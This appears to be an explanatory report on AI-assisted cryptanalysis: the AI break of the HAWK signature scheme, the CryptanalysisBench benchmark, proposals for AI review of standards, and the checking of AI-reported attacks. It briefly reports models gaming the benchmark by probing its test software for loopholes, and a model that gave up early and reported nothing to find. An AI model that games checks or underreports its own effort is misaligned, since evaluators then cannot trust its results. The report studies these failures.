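Judging by the published literature, the claim that HAWK had survived two rounds seems to have rested on the work of a small group of specialists. Straznickas and Weis discuss six papers from 2024 and 2025 on HAWK's lattice problem or close relatives of it. The papers have 14 authors in total, two of whom, Pulles and Wessel van Woerden, helped to design HAWK. That count is a minimum because it leaves out people who worked on more general lattice problems and people who tried to attack HAWK but published nothing.

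NIST's own team was small too. Its report on the second round has 16 authors, who had to assess 14 candidates built on several unrelated kinds of mathematics. Daniel Apon, a former member of that team, said in the May forum thread that studying the novel assumptions looked like a job for the international research community, with NIST judging the results.

Green believes the shortage extends well beyond HAWK. Too few people have studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, even old ones such as RSA, for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist. Green is especially unsure about newer areas, including lattices.

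More attention might not have been enough, however. Van Gent and Pulles wrote in 2025 that key recovery in HAWK had received "significantly more attention" than the separate assumption behind its resistance to forgery, which they thought needed more study. Yet the attack that ended HAWK's candidacy was a key recovery. Reviewers had also missed a simpler flaw. HAWK's specification relied on a 2024 conference paper to claim the extra BUFF protections, and Dao refuted that claim only in June 2026.

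### What do reviewers gain?

Outside reviewers mostly choose their own problems. A successful attack on a well-known candidate makes a good publication, but months of failed attempts usually produce nothing a journal will print, so reviewers have an incentive to choose problems where a break already looks likely. A researcher who needed results had little incentive to pursue a symmetry that experts expected to be out of reach.

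Peer review does not fill the gap. Saarinen notes that some 2026 conference papers are 80 pages long, including 50 pages of proofs that the reviewers did not have to read.

Prize money has a mixed record. In 2023 and 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates offered cash for breaking small versions of McEliece, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes. Each puzzle's number reflected how long a crude search would take, and by the May 2024 deadline nobody had solved one above 83. In 2026 Saarinen solved five of the harder ones, numbered 129 to 252, with a method that came out of AI-assisted experiments. Three took less than seven minutes each on a laptop. Prizes of $10,000 had not led anyone to this method while the contest was open, though it works only on certain unusual parameters and does not threaten the full-size scheme.

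Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that entering HAWK in the competition had succeeded in drawing attention to a new idea and "getting people to test it seriously". He said the team could take the time to understand the ideas properly now that the pressure of standardisation was gone.

The competition's rules help explain that pressure. NIST set a higher bar for structured-lattice schemes, and a larger, more cautious HAWK would not have met it, so the designers had a strong reason to keep the security margin thin. The competition attracted attackers, but it also encouraged the team to submit a design that a moderate improvement in attacks could make unviable.

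Ducas also argued that mathematics needs "constant maintenance", by which he meant classifying, unifying and comparing existing results. AI can now produce new knowledge, but in his view it has not inherited researchers' critical culture of doing this work diligently. The HAWK case partly supports him, because the HAWK team had to help Anthropic's researchers credit the earlier work on which the attack relied. But the AI agents found the attack by connecting published results, which human researchers had not done. Ducas has a stake in this question as a designer of HAWK, though the other attacks that appeared that summer support his claim that people had come close.

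### Two candidates that people broke

Late breaks happened in NIST's competitions before AI models could do this kind of work. In 2022 human researchers broke two candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, that had been studied much longer than HAWK.

| | Rainbow | SIKE | HAWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Signatures | Key establishment | Signatures |
| Underlying design published | 2005 | 2011 | 2022 |
| Entered NIST's process | 2017 | 2017 | 2023 |
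| Attack published | February 2022 | July 2022 | July 2026 |
| Stage reached | Third-round finalist | Fourth round | Third round |
| Keys recovered in practice | A category 1 version, in about 53 hours on a laptop | The smallest proposed version, in about an hour on one processor core | A challenge version, in a few hours on a 96-core server |
| Outcome | NIST did not select it | Its designers declared it insecure | Its designers withdrew it |

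Rainbow came closest to becoming a standard. It was one of three signature finalists, along with the schemes that became ML-DSA and FN-DSA, when Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. NIST announced its winners a little over four months later and left Rainbow out. Alagic, Apon and colleagues set out the agency's decisions in *Status Report on the Third Round*.

Rainbow added a second layer to the oil and vinegar construction, which made it more efficient. Beullens showed that attackers could exploit the extra layer. As with HAWK, there had been warnings, since Beullens had published a weaker attack in 2020. Larger parameters could have restored the lost security, but Rainbow would then have had little advantage over the simpler UOV, which is still a candidate in the current competition.

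SIKE's failure was more complete. In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round as a possible addition to the key-establishment scheme it had just chosen. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack that recovered its keys. *Post-quantum encryption contender is taken out by single-core PC and 1 hour* reported that the attack needed only a single ordinary computer. It broke even the largest version of SIKE in less than a day, so longer keys were not a solution.

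The two parties in a SIKE exchange each had to send extra information about their secret to arrive at the same key. Castryck and Decru broke SIKE using that information and a theorem called "glue-and-split". A commenter on Schneier on Security's *SIKE Broken* (2022) pointed out that the mathematics dated from the late 1990s, well before SIKE, and called the oversight embarrassing. SQIsign, the isogeny scheme in the current competition, does not reveal that extra information, and its designers have since used the mathematics behind the attack to make it faster.

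HAWK's failure does not look unusually late or severe next to those of Rainbow and SIKE. Rainbow's underlying design had been public for about 17 years and SIKE's for 11, compared with less than four for HAWK. The attacks on Rainbow and SIKE recovered keys for versions that their designers had proposed for real use, whereas nobody has done that for HAWK-512. It is hard to argue that HAWK exposed a new defect in NIST's process, because schemes had already survived for many years and then failed quickly once someone had the right idea.

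In each case, the design also had extra structure or revealed extra information that made it efficient or allowed it to work at all, and attackers exploited it. Such features are worth examining early, but their presence does not predict which schemes will fail. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also rely on extra structure, and nobody has found a practical attack on either.

Three cases chosen because they failed cannot show how often review misses a serious flaw. Measuring that would require knowing how many approved schemes have weaknesses that nobody has found. They also cannot show whether AI finds such flaws more reliably than people do. In 2022 there was no capable model to compare with Beullens or with Castryck and Decru, and people were close behind the model on HAWK.

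## Should AI cryptanalysis be a required step in vetting new standards?

Reviewers seem to have missed HAWK's weakness mostly for lack of time and attention, and AI models could supply more of both. Anthropic suggested as much when it announced the attack. It predicted that AI review of specifications like HAWK's would be "a powerful tool" for developing standards, and that designers with capable models would keep improving them. It did not say who should run the reviews or what should follow from them. A formal requirement could take at least four forms:

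- Self-testing: designers run AI models against their own scheme before submitting it, and report what they tried.
- Commissioned review: the standards body pays for an AI review of every candidate in each round and publishes the results.
- Subsidised access: the standards body or an AI company pays for outside researchers to use the strongest models on candidates of their choice.
- A pass mark: a scheme advances only if it survives a stated amount of AI effort, such as a fixed budget or number of hours.

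Self-testing would catch simple mistakes with little effort, but outsiders could not tell how hard a team had tried to break its own work. A commissioned review would treat all candidates alike. Subsidised access would leave researchers to choose their targets, as they do now, so some candidates might still get little attention. A pass mark would change the process most, because finding nothing would count as evidence of security. The evidence so far supports commissioned reviews with published results, but not a pass mark, because nobody knows what share of serious flaws these reviews find.

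### What has NIST said?

NIST had not announced a requirement for AI cryptanalysis by early December 2026. Its competitions rely on open invitations to outside researchers. In *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Liu (2025) encouraged people on NIST's behalf to attack the second-round candidates and look for errors in their specifications and proofs.

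The rules for third-round updates predate the HAWK attack. In *Guidelines for tweaks for the Onramp Round 3 Candidates* (2026), NIST gave the teams until 14 August to submit revised versions that met the requirements of its original 2022 call, which it wrote before AI models could do this kind of cryptanalysis. The deadline fell 17 days after Anthropic's announcement, which left little time to add a new kind of test.

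Cryptographers on NIST's forum were more concerned with how the field should judge attacks that AI systems report, and they turned to that question quickly, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*. Requiring AI review of candidates would produce more of those reports.

In a statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's recent research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also said it was "prudent and urgent" to revisit earlier projections, because "SI" (apparently short for superintelligence) was providing more capable analytic tools. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, those projections concern how long older, quantum-vulnerable encryption will remain adequate. NIST therefore accepts that AI has changed cryptanalysis, but it has applied this to retiring old algorithms and not to vetting new ones.

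### The price of a review and the neglected ciphers

The HAWK work cost about $100,000, so examining each of the eight remaining candidates on the same scale would cost about $800,000 a round. A flaw in a finished standard would be far more expensive. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) point out in *CryptanalysisBench* that breaking one algorithm immediately undermines every system built on it, and that the hardware and firmware containing it take years to replace.

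The $800,000 is probably too low. Anthropic's figure is for a search that succeeded, whereas a search that finds nothing has no natural stopping point. It also leaves out the cost of having people check the models' findings. But even ten times as much would be small compared with the cost of replacing a standard across the world's software and hardware.

AI models can also examine designs that few people have time to study. Anthropic followed the HAWK attack with experiments on several symmetric ciphers. These ciphers scramble data by repeating the same step, called a round, and cryptographers usually test them by attacking versions with fewer rounds. An attack that breaks more rounds leaves the full cipher with a smaller security margin.

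The most striking of these results concerned the Lightweight Encryption Algorithm (LEA), a cipher for low-power devices that appears in an international standard. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2<sup>86</sup> operations, which would take a million processors, each performing a billion operations a second, about 2,500 years. Mythos Preview found an attack that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

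The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a finalist in the competition that produced AES. The earlier published attack needed about 2<sup>90</sup> decryptions. The model improved attacks on Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 by less than tenfold. None of these results threatens the full algorithms, and in July Anthropic still described the work as preliminary.

By comparison, the model made little progress on AES, which cryptographers have studied more than almost any other cipher. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* calculates that the model's attack on 7 of AES-128's 10 rounds improved on the 2013 record by only 2.7 bits, after accounting for the amount of data the attacker needs. This fits the idea that models make the most progress on designs that people have studied least. The evidence is weak, though, because LEA's structure may simply suit the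 model's methods.

According to the same account, the greatest exposure is in algorithms that are "unbroken" only because they are "unexamined". Its examples include proprietary ciphers in industrial equipment, national algorithms and designs for embedded devices. A NIST rule for new candidates would not cover most of these, but buyers could get some of them examined by asking suppliers for an AI review of any cipher that has not been through a public competition.

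A review can be useful even if it finds no attack. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, argues that AI-assisted mathematics can test the assumptions behind public-key schemes and show where confidence is justified. Saarinen likewise expects security to improve, because "AI can't find bugs that aren't there". A failed attack should give more confidence the better the models are at finding flaws that exist.

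### CryptanalysisBench

CryptanalysisBench is the most direct attempt to measure this ability. Its eight authors come from ETH Zurich, Anthropic, Tel Aviv University, the University of Haifa and the Technical University of Berlin. Three work at Anthropic, which developed three of the five models in the main comparison.

The benchmark has 191 tasks, each built around one algorithm. Most of the algorithms are losing entries from four NIST competitions for block ciphers, hash functions, ciphers for small devices and post-quantum schemes. For 49 of them, someone has published a practical attack. The other 142 have no published attack fast enough to run in the test, so Fluri and colleagues also made weakened versions of these at three levels of difficulty.

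In each task, the model receives the algorithm's source code and picks a goal, such as recovering a key or forging a message. A separate program holds the secrets and answers only the requests that a real attacker could make. The model has two hours to write an attack program, which the evaluators then run against fresh secrets. The result depends only on whether the attack works, so no person or AI grades the reasoning. Where a guess would be right half the time, the program must succeed in at least 17 of 20 trials, which would happen by chance about once in 800 attempts. Each model gets two runs at a task and passes if either succeeds.

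| Model | Broken, of 49 with a known practical attack | Broken in at least one version, of 142 others | Share of the others broken at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 8.9% |

The last column overstates how often the models defeated a design that looked sound. Together they broke 14 different schemes at full strength. Ten of those breaks exploited programming errors in the submitted code, and two exploited gaps in the written specification. Only the breaks of SpoC and KINDI exploited flaws in the design itself.

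SpoC, a cipher that encrypts and authenticates data, was a candidate in NIST's competition for ciphers that run on small devices. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 separately found that an attacker could recover its full key after two requests, because of the way SpoC-128 handles empty messages. KINDI, a key-establishment scheme from the first post-quantum competition, came with a proof that it could safely omit a standard protection. Mythos 5 found an attack that exposed an error in the proof. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of either flaw. Apart from the HAWK break, these findings are the best arguments for a review requirement, since both schemes had been through a public competition. But both had lost, so people had little reason to keep studying them.

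A high score does not show that a model would find a new flaw in a new scheme. The attacks on the 49 broken schemes are public and mostly old, so a model may have learned them in training. About 22% of each model's successes in that group exploited faulty code or other implementation weaknesses, not the algorithm. The benchmark also counts only attacks that someone can run. Nobody can run Anthropic's attack on HAWK-512 at full size, so the benchmark would record that scheme as unbroken.

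The time limit has a large effect too. None of the five models broke SIKE within two hours, although researchers had published the attack four years earlier. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task, it broke SIKE in just under nine. With the extra time, it broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, up from 42, and 75 of the others, up from 61. In about 49 of the 57 cases where a failure in the second group became a success, Mythos 5 had already found the weakness in the shorter run but lacked the time to turn it into a working attack.

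### What would a clean result mean?

Requiring AI cryptanalysis could do harm if officials and buyers read "no attack found" as "secure". Suppose that 20 of every 100 candidates have a serious flaw, and that an AI review finds half of these flaws and raises no false alarms. It would catch 10 flawed candidates and give the other 90 a clean result, though 10 of those would also be flawed. A candidate with a clean review would still have about an 11% chance of a serious flaw, down from 20% before the review.

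In general, if a share *p* of candidates is flawed and the review detects a share *d* of the flaws, the chance that a candidate with a clean result is flawed is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). With *p* fixed at 20%, the result depends heavily on the detection rate:

| Share of serious flaws the review finds | Clean results per 100 candidates | Flawed schemes among them | Chance that a clean scheme is flawed |
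|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 18 | 18% |
| 25% | 95 | 15 | 16% |
| 50% | 90 | 10 | 11% |
| 75% | 85 | 5 | 6% |
| 90% | 82 | 2 | 2% |

A review that finds a quarter of the flaws removes five bad candidates out of 100, but the schemes it clears are only slightly more likely to be secure than they were before the review. A commissioned review can therefore be worth paying for even if it misses so many flaws that a pass mark would be misleading.

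Nobody knows which row of the table applies. Mythos 5's score of 42 out of 49, or 86%, would put the remaining risk at about 3%, but that score comes from schemes with published, practical attacks. The number of serious flaws in the 142 other schemes is unknown, so nobody can calculate what share of those flaws the models found. Anthropic's announcement does not help, because it lists the attacks its models discovered but not how many schemes they studied without finding one.

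The best available test of whether models can discover attacks rather than recall them involves AIMer, a signature scheme that was among the winners of South Korea's post-quantum competition. Human researchers published an efficient attack on its underlying cipher in May 2026, after every tested model's reported training cutoff. The attack applies when someone misuses the cipher by combining one secret with many different public values, and it becomes harder with fewer values.

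Fluri and colleagues gave six models the problem at five levels of difficulty. Two models succeeded at each of the three easier levels, using simpler mathematics than the human researchers had. None succeeded at the two hardest, with 15 and 11 public values. The published method, which no model rediscovered, solves the first of these in about one hour and the second in about 33 hours. One scheme is not enough to estimate a detection rate, but the case shows that an AI review can miss an attack that people can find.

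More tests of this kind would narrow the uncertainty. Fluri and colleagues recommend adding new attacks to the benchmark while they are newer than the models' training data. Researchers who discover an attack could also ask several models to break the scheme before publishing the attack. Over a few years, this would produce a record of how often models find flaws they could not have memorised.

Even a well-measured rate would soon be out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, broke only 9 of the 49 schemes with known attacks. Anthropic says that within a year its models went from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. An AI review of HAWK at the start of the second round in 2024 would almost certainly have found nothing, and by 2026 that result would have been worthless. The standards body should therefore date any clean review and repeat it with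 newer models in each round and after it approves a scheme.

The existing process can create false confidence too, since nobody has published how many hours people spent attacking HAWK. People running an AI review can at least record the model, the budget, the instructions and the approaches it tried. The greater danger is that people will stop looking for flaws themselves. If reviewers who would have found half the flaws left the work to a model that found the same half, candidates would be no safer than before.

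### Would a second model help?

Using several models reduces the risk if they miss different flaws. In the illustrative example, a second review that found half of the remaining flaws would cut the chance of a flaw in a cleared scheme from 11% to about 6%. If the second model missed exactly the same flaws as the first, the chance would stay at 11%.

The benchmark results fall between these extremes. Between them, the five models broke 46 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, while the best single model broke 42, so pooling them helped. But their successes overlapped heavily. All five models broke 24 of the schemes, compared with about 11 expected if their results had been unrelated. This is partly because some schemes are much easier to break than others. The models also learn from much the same material, which Saarinen says includes the main public archives of cryptography papers and code.

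Saarinen nevertheless found it "extremely useful" to have models from different vendors check each other, because their training differs. The HAWK break offers some support for this, since GPT-5.6 reportedly produced an attack mathematically different from Anthropic's. A commissioned review should use models from at least two companies, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

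Models can also stop searching too early. When Anthropic first asked Mythos Preview to improve the attacks on shortened AES, the model declined to search seriously and reported that there was "nothing easy to find". The researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model then reorganised its search around new ideas, but it still needed reminders over the following days, including when it proposed switching to another cipher. If the researcher had accepted the first answer, the record would have shown that the model found no new attack, even though it had hardly searched.

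Persistent instructions helped in that case, and a review could include several separate runs with different instructions. Someone also needs to read the logs. On full-strength schemes, Fluri and colleagues found that most models decided the algorithm was secure and spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the test software. GPT-5.5 sent hundreds of automated requests in one such attempt. Opus 4.8 instead built its own copy of the scheme, tested a real attack on it and then conceded. A rule based only on hours or dollars would count all these runs equally.

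### Designing a scheme to pass

A pass mark would give designers a reason to revise a scheme until the chosen model stopped finding attacks. Much of that revision would remove real flaws, but after enough attempts, the remaining flaws would tend to be ones the model was bad at finding. The designers' clean result would then be weaker evidence of security than the same result on a scheme the model had not analysed before. Designers might also add complexity that made analysis harder without making the scheme stronger, although NIST's criteria favour simple designs.

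NIST could limit this by choosing the models and instructions after the submission deadline and switching to newer models in later rounds. It could also require teams to describe the attacks they found during self-testing and the changes they made in response. That would give human reviewers an idea of where a design had been weak.

Setting the pass mark would be difficult. At full strength, most serious candidates would survive any attack that testers could afford to run, so the test would have to use weakened versions. HAWK's designers had published one, HAWK-256. Making such versions is difficult because shrinking a scheme can introduce a weakness that the original doesn't have. In CryptanalysisBench, where an AI model helped to prepare the weakened versions, each tested model had eight or nine successes that relied on weaknesses introduced in this way. If the test also counted attacks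 that were only worked out on paper, human experts would have to check them before anyone could say whether a scheme had passed.

### Who could run the reviews?

Designers and reviewers of candidates do not have equal access to the strongest models. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked cryptanalysis, and they could use Mythos 5 only through their collaboration with Anthropic. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, broke 24 of the 142 schemes that had no practical published attack, while Mythos 5 broke 61. Self-testing under these conditions would favour teams with money or a partner at an AI company.

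Saarinen argues that cryptography needs powerful open models, and that open science must resist control by companies and governments. He compares the restrictions on closed American models to US efforts in the 1990s to control the spread of cryptography. Until open models catch up, a commissioned review would be fairer than self-testing, because the public would pay to have every candidate tested with the same models. But it would make NIST depend on companies that profit from showing how capable their models are. Publishing the full record of each review, including the failures, would make that conflict of interest easier to manage.

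There is good reason to restrict access, since the skill that finds a flaw in a candidate can also find one in an algorithm that people rely on. On 2 December 2026, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies added that the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat.

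The risk is much smaller for candidates, because nobody depends on them yet and an attacker with a capable model can already study their published specifications. Some risk remains, because a method developed against a candidate might also work on a deployed scheme. Reviewers could address this risk by sending the results to the designers and NIST before publishing them, as Anthropic did with the HAWK team.

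The US government may restrict AI cryptanalysis before anyone requires it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their AI cryptography work, according to a Reuters report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*. Soghoian describes the pause as a shutdown imposed by the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and breaks foreign codes. The NSA has proposed requiring security clearances for future research and getting a "first look" at the findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the possible rules include limits on commercial users searching for weaknesses in algorithms. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens the effort to "a secret regulatory regime".

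Soghoian calls it unwise to tell AI companies to stop this research and predicts that it will not work. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large technology companies and independent experts also say such controls would harm national security. The companies have a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions, but the objection is strong for candidates in a standards competition, because the purpose of the competition is to find their flaws.

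A clearance rule would fit badly with how NIST chooses standards. The US normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, but many people who design and attack candidates work abroad, including Ducas in the Netherlands and Saarinen in Finland. Unless the rules exempted schemes under public review, requiring self-testing would shut out many of the teams NIST had invited to compete.

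## Who checks the attacks that AI systems report?

If standards bodies commission AI reviews, they will receive more reports of attacks, and someone will have to find out which ones are real. How long that takes depends largely on whether anyone can run the attack. Anyone can test a program that recovers secret keys, but when an attack needs too much computation to carry out, experts have to check the argument for it line by line. Anthropic published one attack of each kind on 28 July 2026.

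### Testing an attack that runs

A sceptic can repeat Anthropic's HAWK-256 demonstration by giving the program a freshly generated public key. If HAWK's official software accepts the resulting signature, the attack works, and checking this requires no knowledge of lattices. Green, writing on Cryptography Engineering, calls this kind of verification "extremely easy", and Apon confirmed the HAWK result within hours. Anthropic is much more confident in its attack on 13 rounds of LEA than in its AES result, because researchers can pick a random key and watch the LEA attack recover it.

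The successful run covered only the deliberately weak HAWK-256, so people had to check the figures for the larger versions on paper. But the run made it very unlikely that the central idea was wrong, so reviewers could concentrate on how much computation the attack needs.

### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's other main result was an attack on 7 of AES-128's 10 rounds. The best earlier attack, from 2013, needed work equal to about 2<sup>99</sup> encryptions. The new one needs between 2<sup>89.3</sup> and 2<sup>91.4</sup>, depending on the counting method, which makes it 200 to 800 times faster. One stage of the 2013 attack tried all 256 values of one byte of the key. Mythos Preview found a comparison that has the same result whatever that byte is, so the attacker doesn't need to guess the byte at that stage.

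Neither attack threatens AES, because both require the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> blocks of attacker-chosen data under a single key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), an engineer's walkthrough, calculates that just transmitting that much data at a terabyte a second would take roughly 20 trillion years.

Nobody can run the attack to test it. A million processors, each performing a billion encryptions a second, would need more than 20,000 years. If the analysis had underestimated the work by a factor of a thousand, the attack would offer no improvement, and nobody could discover the mistake by running it. The model took about a week to find the attack. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, then spent several hundred hours over nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct.

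In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini describe testing the attack in parts. They ran the complete attack on a miniature cipher modelled on AES, with a 24-bit key, and recovered all eight keys they tried. On seven-round AES-128, they used their knowledge of the key to skip two steps that were impractical to run, and recovered the key in all 50 trials. The attack also requires that right guesses be easy to tell from wrong ones. To check this, they tried all 4.3 billion values of one part of the key, and only the correct value matched.

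Green questioned how "real" the speedup was, since nobody could run the attack. Nasr and Carlini had timed the basic steps of the old and new attacks on the same machine. Their timings imply that the new attack is about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published, while counting operations gives a figure of about 840. If the 2013 attack gets the same programming improvements, the speedup falls to about 115 times. The speedup therefore looks real, but the upper end of the claimed range is generous.

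Outside commentators generally accepted the result but thought it was minor. Green called it a small increment in knowledge, interesting mainly for its techniques. The cryptographer Jon Callas wrote that it was "a real result, but it's not a big deal" (Callas (2026), in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*). The engineer who produced the walkthrough called it a "clever incremental result" that outsiders had only just begun to review. Nasr and Carlini thank six academic cryptographers for comments on a draft. Two of the six devised the 2013 attack and were well placed to check the result, but being thanked does not mean that they endorsed it.

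### A quantum claim that nobody could run

Nine days after Anthropic's announcement, a human researcher made a much more alarming claim. Simon (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, claimed to have found an efficient quantum method for a problem closely tied to lattices. Daniel Simon is a researcher at Amazon Web Services whose 1994 quantum algorithm helped inspire Shor's.

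The problem involves the symmetries of a regular polygon with an enormous number of sides. Shor's algorithm can find a hidden shift when the only symmetries are rotations. In the podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2026), the lattice cryptographer Chris Peikert explains that adding reflections seems to take away the quantum computer's advantage. Earlier researchers had shown how to convert important lattice problems into this one. Peikert's understanding was that a correct algorithm for it would break more or less all lattice cryptography, though an attacker would still need a large quantum computer.

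According to *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026), the manuscript appeared in the main public archive for cryptography on 6 August. Simon labelled it a preliminary draft. Reviewers could not test the algorithm on a small example, because it needs a quantum computer far beyond existing ones. The number of quantum samples it uses grows at least as fast as *n*<sup>13</sup>, where *n* measures the size of the problem, so even *n* = 10 would require trillions.

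*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (Ivezic, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Ivezic runs a quantum-security consultancy. Much of the checking took place on a Discord server. Participants included Simon himself, Bernstein, Apon, Jaques and Elena Kirshanova, who had co-written one of the results Simon relied on. By 9 August they had found gaps in two of the main steps. Apon tried to repair one of these steps, got stuck, and on 10 August called it "clearly false". Simon posted a revised draft the next day, and Apon answered the same night with a one-page counterexample.

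Even finding a flaw in the proof did not settle whether the algorithm worked, because a correct algorithm can come with a faulty proof. Peikert made this point on 13 August, calling the finding "an insufficient conclusion". That same day, Bernstein (2026) described a more general version of the method in *Relaxing constraints in Simon’s algorithm* and took no position on whether either version worked.

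On 15 August, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) proved in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* that the algorithm itself cannot work. Each quantum sample is labelled with an ordinary number, and they showed that Simon's method effectively uses only the leading third of that number's digits. They then proved that any algorithm of this general type that uses so little of the labels can guess a particular bit of the secret barely better than chance. They also released a machine-checked version of the proof, which Bernstein pointed out the same day. Ragavan had earlier advised Simon on part of the draft.

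Guo and Yang (2026) soon gave rigorous versions of Simon's four supporting results in *Rigorous Statements and Proofs of the Lemmas in Simon's Algorithm*, but noted that these did not prove the algorithm correct.

Simon first added a note to the archive page saying that he was evaluating the refutation. Ivezic reports that Simon responded in another note on 7 October and posted a revised paper on 8 October. Gupte and colleagues had not withdrawn their result by 11 October. Their theorem covers a broad class of algorithms, so a successful revision would probably have to use the labels much more.

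Public checking refuted the draft nine days after it appeared, which is fast for a claim this difficult. But the draft had the attention of some of the world's leading specialists, largely because of Simon's record and what was at stake. An unknown author with the same proof might have waited much longer for an answer.

### What if such claims arrive every week?

Cryptographers dealt with false alarms before AI models could write papers. In the thread *New quantum algorithm proposing polynomial time attack on AES* (Doge Protocol, 2022), a member of NIST's mailing list asked others to verify a paper claiming an efficient quantum attack on AES. Another member replied six minutes later that the archive had already withdrawn the paper.

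Other claims take more work to dismiss. Zhang (2025), in *Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms*, proposed a repair for a failed 2024 quantum attack on lattices. Apon (2025) wrote a rebuttal, *So about that Quantum Lattice Thing*, after finding that the first version of the algorithm could compute the answer only if it was given the answer to begin with. Apon then had to revise the rebuttal when Zhang's paper changed.

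AI models make such papers easier to produce and harder to dismiss at a glance. Green warns that models are much better at producing results that look real than results that are real. Volunteers have often been able to ignore a claim because its author plainly did not know the field, but a model can give a false result the right vocabulary, references and layout.

Correct results also take time to review. Peikert describes three papers, some crediting AI, that appeared within about three days. All three improved an 11-year-old record for a lattice problem, using more or less the same technique. The improvement did not seem to affect the security of lattice schemes, but someone had to read the papers to find that out. Anthropic expects validation to become a bottleneck in cryptography, as it already has for software bugs.

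Nasr and Carlini spent nearly a month checking the AES result, which is about eight weeks of labour between them. As a rough estimate, one such result a week would keep about eight people busy full time. Specialists would be faster, since Nasr and Carlini had to learn much of the subject first, but there are few specialists, and a company can run many copies of a model at once.

Researchers also get little credit for checking attacks, because confirming someone else's attack usually does not lead to a publication. Nasr and Carlini put their names on the AES paper because they validated the work and take responsibility for it, although they credit the model with the technical contributions. If credit goes to whoever posts first, researchers have a reason to publish a model's output before they have checked it properly. The three near-identical lattice papers suggest how close such races can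 be. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, which runs the archive, was already discussing policies on AI-generated content for authors and reviewers in October 2025, according to its board minutes.

### Demonstrations on smaller versions

Asking for working code would remove many false alarms. Members of a mailing list could give priority to any attack that recovers newly generated keys from a reduced version of the scheme, and a volunteer could run that test in an afternoon.

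Small versions can mislead, however. The flawed June attack on HAWK succeeded in a few trials at a toy size and in none at twice that size. The test on miniature AES could show that the parts of the attack fit together, but not that the attack saves any work, because the attack first has to build a table with about 2<sup>36</sup> entries, while trying every possible 24-bit key takes only 2<sup>24</sup> attempts.

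A strict rule would also exclude claims like Simon's, which nobody can demonstrate and which would matter most if true. Reviewers have good reason to put a claim without a demonstration lower in the queue, but they should still read it.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. This works very well when the claim is short and easy to state. In July 2026, for example, the AI model Claude Fable helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports a verification in another proof assistant, Isabelle, and notes that Lean verifications appeared on the day the counterexample was announced.

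Attacks on ciphers are harder to state formally. Green points out that experts still have to check whether the formal theorem states what its authors intended. The AES paper includes a machine-checked Lean proof that false matches are extremely rare. But the theorem assumes that wrong guesses produce random values, and it covers a longer fingerprint of the data than the one the attack stores. Nasr and Carlini say that they could not prove the property they needed, so they rely on measurements.

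Flawed formal statements can also waste reviewers' time. In January 2026, Lean users discussed a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. One of them remembered the formal statement behind it as mostly AI-generated and full of issues, according to the Zulip Chat Archive (2026). Another, Alex Kontorovich, hoped the claim would "go away on its own". Extra assumptions cause similar trouble. Jason Rute, writing in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) a few days earlier, estimated that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

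The checking software can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The proof checker Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the core program that checks proofs, according to a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers pushed a fix an hour after they received the bug report. According to release notes from Lean (2026), the false proof could also get past Comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

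Less than a week earlier, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a flaw outside the kernel let Lean accept a nonsensical proof.

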